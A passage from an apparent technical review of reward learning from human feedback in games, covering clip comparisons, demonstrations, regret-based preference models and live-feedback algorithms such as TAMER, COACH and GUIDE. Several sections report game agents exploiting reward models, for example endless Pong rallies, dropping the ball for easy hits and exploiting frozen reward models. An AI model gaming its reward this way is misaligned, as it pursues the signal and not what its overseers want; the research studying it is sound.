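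The Atari games needed more feedback, 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results varied more. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout, though they improved a lot. In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

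Training on people's feedback and training on a program's feedback gave the most different results in Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by acting at random, so neither the true score nor a program that compared clips by that score gave it much to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm.

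### Driving level with other cars

For Enduro, the researchers told contractors to favour clips in which the agent passed as many cars as possible. In a separate experiment, the researchers judged the clips themselves and favoured those in which the agent stayed level with the other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons, it stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the game. The game and the training method were the same in both experiments, so the comparisons had led the agent to adopt a behaviour that the game's score discourages.

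The researchers also trained a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the result was less elegant than the backflip trained with under an hour of human judging.

People who know which strategy they want can therefore sometimes get it by comparing clips. But driving level with other cars is easy to recognise in a clip of under two seconds, and a slow economic plan is not. The researchers also collected separate comparisons for passing and for driving level, and no agent had to work out which suited the situation. The agent that drove level became confused when the background changed, although the game and the goal stayed the same.

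### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues also tested stopping feedback early. A program supplied comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the agent then continued to learn from the finished reward model. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, resulting in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

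DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged and can overestimate them. In Pong, the early clips probably showed many missed balls and few long rallies or winning shots, so the reward model would have learned that missing is bad, but little about whether a long rally is better than a winning shot.

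Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives 0.1 for each step of a rally, 1 for winning a point, and nothing for the 20 steps before the next serve. Winning the point earns 1 over the winning step and the 20 steps after it, while continuing the rally for those 21 steps earns 2.1, so the agent never finishes the rally.

If feedback continues, a rater soon compares a clip of a rally with a clip of a winning shot and chooses the winning shot. To fit that choice, the reward model has to lower its score for the rally or raise its score for the winning shot. This correction depends on the agent still winning a point now and then, because a rater would judge two clips of rallies a tie, which gives the model no information about how rallies compare with winning.

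### Adding demonstrations in nine Atari games

Some games are so hard to explore that a beginner produces almost nothing worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine games of each title.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
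3. A rater compared clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned from the answers.
4. The agent trained on the predicted reward while the rater went on comparing new clips. Throughout, the training also pushed the agent towards the expert's choices in the situations that the expert had recorded.

The nine games included three that are particularly hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Most experiments used simulated comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. A person would need about nine hours to make that many. The table gives average scores for agents trained with all 6,800 comparisons and for agents that learned from the same demonstrations and the true score.

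| Game | Expert | Agent with comparisons | Agent with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

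The agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye when trained on comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations helped in those games but made the agent worse at Enduro, where the expert was a relatively poor driver. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually stopped training the agent to favour the expert's choices, it improved in Enduro and got worse in the games that depended on demonstrations.

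In Breakout, a player can score by breaking the wall of bricks from the front or by opening a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The expert never tunnelled, and Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent's score depended greatly on whether it discovered the tunnel. In one version of the method, software added extra comparisons by automatically marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early agent. This helped in the three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, because preferring the expert's play trained the reward model to favour the weaker strategy.

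In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that can shoot enemies and collect divers. Bringing the divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting. The agent trained on comparisons never learned to surface, because the comparisons did not show how much larger the reward for surfacing with divers was, and because the penalty for ending a game was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time the agent gained by staying underwater. It kept collecting the quick, small rewards and scored 500, while the agent trained on the true score reached 12,400.

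The learning algorithm also affects the results considerably. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored about 1,600 when trained on simulated comparisons without demonstrations, while the 2017 agent, which used a different algorithm, scored 0. In Beamrider, the 2017 agent scored 10,000 and the later agent 3,000. A poor score in one game is therefore weak evidence that the feedback caused it.

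### When raters try to help

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on human comparisons. Beamrider was the only game in which these agents did better than agents trained on a program's comparisons. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about equally well in most of the other games.

In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive movements without making progress.

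Raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. Simulated errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot of harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative.

The raters in Enduro had also rewarded progress instead of results, which helped because getting closer to the car in front usually leads to passing it. In Pong, a player must hit the ball to win but can keep hitting it forever without winning. A rater who rewards an intermediate step in a strategy game, such as building a large army, similarly risks rewarding play that doesn't lead to a win.

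### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues ran the retraining test in all nine games, using reward models from their most successful runs with simulated comparisons. No new agent did significantly better than the original, although one might expect a finished reward model to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games that are hard to explore, the new agents exploited the reward model and did much worse.

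The reward models mostly matched the true score over 1,000 steps but were less accurate over 25 steps, where they could place a reward slightly too early or too late. In some games, an agent can exploit that error by repeating the moment the model rewards.

Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the true score but no persistent reward hacking when they continued to collect feedback. Continued feedback does not work reliably in every environment, since new comparisons failed to correct the agent's behaviour in robot experiments by Tien and colleagues.

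### Two accounts of what people judge

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. They built the same assumption into their formula, in which a person prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. This shortfall is the clip's regret. If every action has a certain result,

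regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible play would collect from state s onwards. The first term is the best final score that was possible when the clip began, and the bracket is the best final score still possible when it ends. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A).

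One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

The same difference can determine whether a fast or a slow winning strategy is favoured. Suppose a war game gives 1 point for capturing a village and 10 for winning. One clip shows the opening turns of a player who rushes and captures a village, and another shows those of a player who builds up forces and captures nothing. On a large map both strategies win, but the builder can capture two villages on the way. On a small map the opponent attacks before the builder is ready, and the builder loses after capturing two villages.

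| Map | Clip | Partial return | Best score still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Rush | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Large | Build | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Small | Rush | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Small | Build | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Raters who judge by partial return prefer the rush 73% of the time on both maps. Raters who judge by regret prefer it 27% of the time on the large map and almost always on the small one. Their answers can change with the map only because they already know how each strategy turns out. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret account assumes people can recognise the best play, which people with little expertise are less likely to do.

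Adding a constant to every step's reward raises the partial return of equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them by partial return can't reveal the constant. Judging by regret can also help here, because the constant can change which play is best, and so change raters' answers. If a rush wins in 20 turns and a build in 60, for example, adding 0.1 per turn raises the build's total by 4 points more than the rush's. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by turning each game into one continuous episode.

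### Learning the wrong quantity from the right answers

A learning algorithm built on the assumption that people compare behaviour by partial return (the sum of rewards) may misinterpret the answers of people who judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The optimal advantage of an action is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The algorithm can fit regret-based answers perfectly by learning the optimal advantage and treating it as reward.

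In the example, judgements from the large map would then teach the algorithm that building is worth 0 and rushing −1. An agent trained on those values builds on both maps, which is correct on the large map but loses on the small one. If the algorithm had recovered the points for villages and victory, a new agent could have worked out that rushing is better on the small map. The raters' answers were correct in both cases. The mistake matters only when the map changes, so good play on the large map would not reveal it.

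Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people to test which account fits real people. The participants watched clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep, having learned beforehand how much each was worth. The regret model predicted their answers better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It gave the answer people chose a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The advantage is modest, and a good deal of people's behaviour fits neither account.

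Both models led to near-optimal driving when they had enough human comparisons, but the regret model succeeded more often with small samples. The regret model also did better at every sample size on 100 randomly generated maps with simulated raters, where each model learned from answers that followed its own assumptions.

### Teaching raters to follow one account

Instead of fitting the formula to people, a developer could try to fit people to the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the same delivery world:

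- showing raters each clip's partial return or regret
- teaching them to calculate one of these quantities and practise using it
- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended account ranks higher.

| Method | Intended account | People (method / control) | Control group | With the method |
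|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the number had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, which would make the raters unnecessary. Training raters worked for both accounts, partial return and regret. Changing the question moved people towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret, which already fitted the control group fairly well. In a version of the delivery world where tunnels sent the van to random places, changing the question did not significantly move people towards the intended account.

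Answers that fitted a formula better did not always produce a better reward model. Raters trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return formula much better, yet the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities that partial return leaves unresolved. These raters also agreed less with the rule they had been taught, averaging 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for raters trained on regret.

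The training and question experiments were small. Their significance tests use hundreds of answers, but from only nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual raters could have a large influence. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. Suitable raters might be even harder to find for a real strategy game, which is much harder to understand than the delivery world.

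Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to a different task. Ten people per group learned in the delivery world and then judged clips of a spaceship in a world with different rewards. Training on partial return raised agreement from 60% to 86%. Training on regret made no difference (73% in both groups), and those raters found it harder to concentrate. Calculating regret in an unfamiliar world requires working out the best possible play, which is the hardest part of the task in a game with several winning strategies.

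The raters' way of judging carried over to the spaceship world, but the researchers still collected new comparisons there and fitted a new reward model to them. Christiano and colleagues did the same for every game, and Ibarz and colleagues reused each frozen reward model in the game it came from, so neither study tests whether a reward model from a simple game would work in a harder one.

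## Studies in which people give feedback while the agent plays

A person who trains an agent live sees one stream of behaviour and has to praise or criticise it within a second or two, whereas people who compare recorded clips can take their time and have two examples to compare. But the live trainer can watch the agent improve and respond to what it does next.

Live feedback is often just positive or negative, so its effect depends on how the learning algorithm uses it. An algorithm can treat feedback as a value to predict, as a judgement of the agent's current policy, or as evidence about which action is right. The choice matters less when each state has one good action. In the toy war game, where rushing and building both win but mixing them loses, the choice can determine whether the agent learns one winning strategy or both.

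### A value to predict: TAMER

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the feedback that the trainer would give to each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Let Ĥ(s, a) be the predicted feedback for action a in state s. When the trainer gives feedback h, the simplest version of the update is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction moves part of the way towards the latest feedback. A later version, Deep TAMER, makes the predictions with a neural network and adjusts it to reduce the same error. Neither version adds up rewards over future steps, because both rely on the trainer to take the consequences into account.

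TAMER can represent several good actions. If the trainer praises rushing and building equally, it predicts equally high feedback for both. Problems arise when the strength of the praise changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with a rapid burst of rewards, then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward.

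Suppose the predicted feedback is 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward (these numbers are invented). If the agent stays and receives a single reward, which counts as 1, an α of 0.5 lowers the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for driving forward. In the war game, a trainer who praised the agent's first rush enthusiastically but its tenth only mildly could push it away from rushing in the same way. That would do no harm if the agent switched to building, but it might switch to the blend.

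### A comment on the current policy: COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people change their praise for a good reason, because they judge an action against what the agent usually does. To test this, they asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing the green cells. A program controlled the dog, which did not learn. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog walk through the green cells, some saw an alright dog take an unnecessary detour, and some saw a good dog take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

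| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating for the first step of the detour | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action will therefore misinterpret feedback from people who are training an improving agent.

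COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats feedback as the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start. The update to the policy's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a|s)

where f is the feedback and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, so any praise strengthens an action, however faint the praise is, and silence changes nothing.

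The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, yet people gave the dog that had always taken the detour an average of −18.

The next table shows the advantages in the war game if rushing and building are each worth 10 and the blend is worth 0.

| What the agent currently does | Rush | Blend | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
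| Always blends | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Rushes half the time and blends half the time | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Always rushes | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A trainer who follows the formula praises both winning strategies while the agent is losing. Once the agent always rushes, the trainer has no reason to praise building, because building is no better than rushing. If building were worth 9, less than rushing, the trainer would criticise it. MacGlashan and colleagues prove only that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and always rushing can be one. COACH also adjusts the policy directly, so it leaves no reward model from which a new agent could learn the other strategy.

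COACH worked well on the wheeled robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. For one of the harder behaviours, the trainer taught the robot to approach a ball and turn away when close, and then to do the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the result shows what an expert can do with COACH.

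### Evidence about the right action: policy shaping and strategy-aware learning

A third group of methods assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind and that each piece of feedback is a clue to it. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, call their version strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL. The "strategy" here is the trainer's habit of giving or withholding feedback. SABL starts by considering every action in a state equally likely to be the right one. After each piece of feedback, it applies Bayes' rule:

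new P(a is right) ∝ P(feedback | a is right) × old P(a is right)

It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer also stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action they consider right, and μ⁻ after one they consider wrong. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action is right
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action is wrong

If a trainer usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. Silence is then fairly strong evidence of a mistake.

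In two studies with volunteers, some recruited for their experience in training dogs, people mainly rewarded good actions in 125 of 227 sessions and gave feedback on both good and bad actions in 93. Giving feedback on both was much more common among paid workers recruited online. The volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time.

The volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 directions. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm similar to TAMER and 19% for another that treats silence as a reward of zero. This version of SABL ignored silence. A version that inferred each trainer's habits from their earlier feedback, and then also learned from silence, needed significantly fewer steps to learn the whole task. But every rat had exactly one correct response, and the dog's choice had no effect on where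 the next rat appeared.

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a similar calculation but learns nothing from silence. Let Δ(a) be the number of times the trainer has approved of action a, minus the number of times they have disapproved. Then

P(a is right) ∝ ((1 − ε)/ε)^Δ(a)

SABL gives the same result when it ignores the times the trainer gives no feedback. Both methods assume that each state has one right action. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that several actions may be optimal, but assume that the trainer knows only one and is trying to communicate it.

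When ε is 0.1, each approval makes an action nine times as likely relative to the others, so praise for one winning strategy makes the other less likely.

| Feedback so far | Rush | Build | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush praised once | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Rush and build praised once each | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Rush praised twice, build once | 89% | 10% | 1% |

In the last row, the trainer has never criticised building, yet the method calculates that building is probably wrong. SABL always takes the most probable action, so after the first piece of praise the agent would keep rushing. It would keep winning but learn nothing more about building. Treating silence as criticism would make this worse if the trainer praised only their favourite strategy.

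### A set of acceptable actions: any-label learning

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) avoid this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* by letting the user treat several actions as equally good. Their agent alternates between practising on its own and receiving critiques. In a critique session, the user watches a replay of the agent's play, pausing and scrolling back and forth, and labels any of the available actions as good or bad.

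Let O(s) be the full set of actions that the user considers best in state s. The policy should give this set as much total probability as possible:

π(O(s)|s) = the sum of π(a|s) over all actions a in O(s)

How the policy divides probability among the acceptable actions makes no difference, so Judah and colleagues call this any-label learning.

Users rarely label every acceptable action. In their experiments, Judah and colleagues assume that every action labelled good is in the set, that every action labelled bad is outside it, and that each unlabelled action has a 50% chance of being in it. The expected probability that the policy chooses an acceptable action is then

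½ × (1 + π(good|s) − π(bad|s))

where π(good|s) and π(bad|s) are the total probabilities of the actions with each label. The loss L is the negative logarithm of this expression, added up over the labelled states.

| Labels | Always rush | Always build | Always blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush good, blend bad | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rush and build good, blend bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An unlabelled strategy gets half the maximum score, and its score does not fall when the user praises another one. If the user labels both strategies good, the agent can use either or mix them without penalty.

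The game's own reward can then decide between them. Judah and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

λU − (1 − λ)L

where U is the estimated return from practice games and λ sets how much practice counts compared with the critiques. The system tries 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and keeps whichever policy plays best. On a map that favours building, practice can therefore shift the agent from rushing to building without contradicting the user.

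However, the objective treats each state separately. If a user labels army spending good on one turn and economic spending good on the next, the agent can do both and end up with a mix of the two strategies. The critiques alone would not reveal this mistake, but practice could, because the agent would lose.

### Ten people teach tactical battles

Judah and colleagues tested their method in Wargus, a real-time strategy game, with battles between five friendly and five enemy units. The agent chose which unit each of its fighters should attack, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy. They used two maps of similar difficulty that differed only in where the units started.

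Ten people unfamiliar with the system took part, and six of them had a background in computer science. Each taught one agent with critiques alone for 30 minutes and another, on a different map, with critiques and practice for 60 minutes. The score is the total health of the surviving units, counted as positive if the agent's side wins and negative if it loses.

| Score reached | Critiques only | Critiques and practice |
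|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 people | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

(For a score of 50 with practice, the paper prints a total of 6, but its figures for the two maps add up to 8.)

An agent that learned from the game's reward alone scored only −7 on one map and 12 on the other after 500 battles, which took much longer than the sessions with users, so the feedback clearly helped. The practice seems to have added nothing, probably because of how the sessions went. Users had to wait three to seven minutes for each round of practice, and most gave the critique-only agent nearly twice as much advice. Some agents also played poorly after practice and apparently ignored earlier critiques, which frustrated users.

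To separate the two effects, Judah and colleagues took the critiques from the best and worst trainers on each map and let the agent practise for 100 battles with no one waiting for it to finish.

| Map and trainer | Good and bad labels | Critiques only | Critiques and practice | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, trainer A | 33 | 160 | 161 | −79 |
| Map 1, trainer B | 115 | −96 | 93 | −79 |
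| Map 2, trainer C | 36 | 21 | 88 | −34 |
| Map 2, trainer D | 91 | 64 | 119 | −34 |

Practice made little difference to trainer A's agent, which already played well, but with it trainer B's agent went from losing to winning. Trainer B had given more than three times as many labels as trainer A. A few good critiques helped more than many poor ones, and the game's reward made up for much of the difference.

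These agents learned and fought on the same map against the same program. The experiment shows that people without special training can teach an agent to win a tactical battle, but it did not test whether the agent would win on the other map.

### Five advisers in StarCraft

In *Human Guided Ensemble Learning in StarCraft*, Verstraeten, Rădulescu and colleagues tested whether several people can guide one agent at the same time. The agent fought a single enemy that could attack only at close range. The agent died if it rushed at the enemy. The best strategy was to walk down, then right, and shoot from behind trees that the enemy could not get past. Every step carried a small penalty, which created an incentive to rush because rushing ended the fight quickly.

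The researchers told the advisers beforehand which strategies were good and bad. During the first five fights, the advisers could reward the agent's actions but not punish them, and the researchers slowed the game to give them time. The agent then played 195 fights on its own. Each adviser's rewards trained a separate sub-agent through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The sub-agents ranked the available actions, and the agent usually chose the action with the highest total rank.

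The paper's first five authors, who had practised and knew how the agent worked, formed one group of advisers. Two other groups of five were new to advising. Over nine trials, the authors' group did slightly better in the end than a single expert, but the expert's agent learned faster and took far fewer steps in the early fights. Of the three groups, only the authors' clearly beat an agent with no advice, and one of the newcomer groups took the longest to learn.

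Verstraeten and colleagues suspect that the advisers interfered with one another. The agent estimated the effects of its horizontal and vertical position separately, so praise for walking down in one place also affected what it did in unrelated places. A single expert could correct for this by choosing when to start praising the turn to the right, but five people would have had to switch at the same moment without communicating.

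When there are several winning strategies, ranking can also score a blend of them as highly as the strategies themselves. Suppose rush and build both win, and one sub-agent ranks rush first, the blend second and build third, while another ranks them in the opposite order. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, all three get 4 points, although neither sub-agent ranks the blend first. The StarCraft task did not test this, because it had only one good strategy, which everyone knew.

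### Fifty trainers and three games

The studies described so far used small groups or very simple tasks. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, and Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, each report results from 50 trainers. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the Overcooked experiments.) CREW is a software platform for studying people and AI agents together, and GUIDE is a training method tested on it. Both papers use the same three games:

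- In Bowling, the agent rolls a ball ten times and scores a point for each pin it hits.
- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze that it can see only as it explores.
- In one-on-one Hide-and-Seek, it searches the same kind of maze for an opponent that runs away according to fixed rules.

In the two maze games, the agent loses a point for every step and gains ten for success, and each round lasts at most 15 seconds. People gave about ten minutes of feedback per game, although CREW reports five minutes for Bowling. The researchers tested the agents in conditions that did not occur in training.

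| Method | Human feedback | Game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | None | Yes |
| c-Deep TAMER, a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions | Positive and negative buttons | No |
| GUIDE | A continuous rating, given by moving the mouse | Yes |

GUIDE trains its agent with DDPG and adds the person's rating to the game's reward at each step, so comparing it with DDPG alone isolates the effect of the feedback fairly well.

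Both papers report results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. They plot the success rates as curves and state only the differences in the text. With the top 15 trainers, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and 50% higher than c-Deep TAMER's. On average across all 50, GUIDE beat DDPG "by a large margin" and c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, which gives a reward after every roll, the three methods did about equally well.

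Agents trained on human feedback without the game's reward had mixed results. In the CREW study, c-Deep TAMER agents trained by the top 15 trainers beat standard reinforcement learning by about ten points in Bowling and learned faster in Find Treasure. In Hide-and-Seek, they did no better than agents trained only on the game's reward.

The gap between GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER does not isolate the effect of the game's reward, because GUIDE's trainers also gave more detailed ratings and its agents planned ahead instead of seeking immediate approval. Neither paper tested GUIDE's ratings without the game's reward.

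Much of the benefit seems to have come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's, but the difference had disappeared by the end of training. Human feedback also helped exploration in the racing game Enduro. The trainers helped the agents reach a goal sooner, but the agents could also have found it on their own.

These results are good evidence of generalisation to new levels but weaker evidence about strategy, because each maze game has one goal and the hider follows the same rules in every round. Zhang and colleagues list tasks with complex strategies as future work.

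### When trainers' standards change

After the trainer leaves, GUIDE uses ratings from a neural network trained to imitate the trainer's. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the GUIDE data to examine how well this works, and found that people often rated similar behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers praise an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to go straight for the goal, which fits what MacGlashan and colleagues found with the virtual dog.

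Suppose that a trainer always rates exploring 0.4 higher than standing still but becomes stricter over time.

| Behaviour | Early rating | Late rating | Share of examples that are early | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.6 | −0.2 | 10% | −0.12 |
| Standing still | 0.2 | −0.6 | 90% | 0.12 |

The agent mostly stands still early in training and mostly explores later. A network that learns the average rating gives standing still a higher score than exploring, although the trainer never thought it was better.

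Pref-GUIDE therefore turns the ratings into comparisons. It compares every pair among ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, to get 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating range, it counts them as a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, every comparison between the two behaviours would favour exploring.

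Agents continued training on these reward models for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With feedback from the top 15 trainers, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse in Find Treasure, which Ji and Chen attribute to noisy ratings from some trainers.

In a strategy game, an agent seldom switches from a rush to a build within five seconds, so nearly all such short comparisons would be between moments of the same strategy. The reward model could learn what makes a good rush and what makes a good build without learning which is better on a given map. Longer windows would include more comparisons between strategies, but they would also bring back the problem of changing standards.

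### Conditions that went with strong policies

Trainer skill mattered in nearly every study. In the GUIDE study, people who did well on tests of mental rotation and of fitting shapes together tended to train better agents. The researchers chose the top 15 by test score, not by their agents' results, so the difference is not just a result of selecting the people whose agents did best. It may still partly reflect attention, since people who concentrate are likely to do better at both the tests and the training. None of the tests measured understanding of the game's strategy, which probably distinguished trainers A and B in Wargus.

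Well-timed feedback also helped. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and an algorithm that ignores the delay attributes the feedback to the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues matched each rating to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the maze games. People with faster reflexes trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek, the fastest of the three games.

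A correction of a second or two does not help with a decision whose result appears minutes later. COACH partly solves this by letting the trainer choose how far back praise applies. The credit halves about every half second into the past for ordinary praise and only about every four minutes for strong praise, so the trainer could in principle reward a whole plan once it has succeeded. But strong praise also credits every mistake along the way. Judah and colleagues let people pause and scroll back, so they could judge an early move after seeing its result.

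Pooling several trainers worked when they did not have to coordinate, unlike the StarCraft advisers, who had to influence the same agent at the same time. In a second version of Pref-GUIDE, each of the 50 trainers' reward models voted on every comparison, and Ji and Chen trained a final reward model on the share of votes. If 35 models voted for one clip and 15 for the other, the label was 0.7. This version did best in all three games, whether the results covered the top 15 trainers or all 50. In both maze games, it also beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Putting everyone's data into a single reward model worked better in Bowling but worse in the mazes.

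Voting suited these games because all the trainers wanted the agent to do the same thing. If trainers preferred different winning strategies, the majority's choice would prevail, as it does when one reward model learns from raters who disagree.

The game's reward helped to correct trainer B's bad feedback, and it can also stop an agent from collecting praise instead of finishing the task. GUIDE's ratings run from −1 to 1, so a trainer who gives a 1 for every step of exploring cancels the game's one-point penalty per step. The agent still gains by finding the treasure soon, because it discounts the ten-point reward more the later it arrives. Without the game's reward, the agent would get a point per step for exploring and nothing for finding the treasure, so it would do better to keep exploring until time ran out.

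Continued learning after the trainer left was also associated with better results, at least when the reward model was good. In Pref-GUIDE's maze games, this stage lasted five times as long as the human feedback. However, this stage was easier than the retraining test because each agent resumed from a saved copy with its trained policy and its record of past experience. The game also stayed the same during this stage, so the reward models never had to score a strategy that only a new map or opponent would have made worthwhile.

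## Agents in large games: choosing one strategy among many

An agent that starts out acting at random will eventually do something worth praising in a small game, but it may never do so in a modern console game, because a match takes thousands of decisions, each based on a moving image. Developers therefore often begin with imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict what human players did in recorded games. The resulting agent learns many ways of playing, good and bad. Unlike in Atari, feedback then has to make the agent settle on one of the behaviours it already has.

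### Three ways off an island

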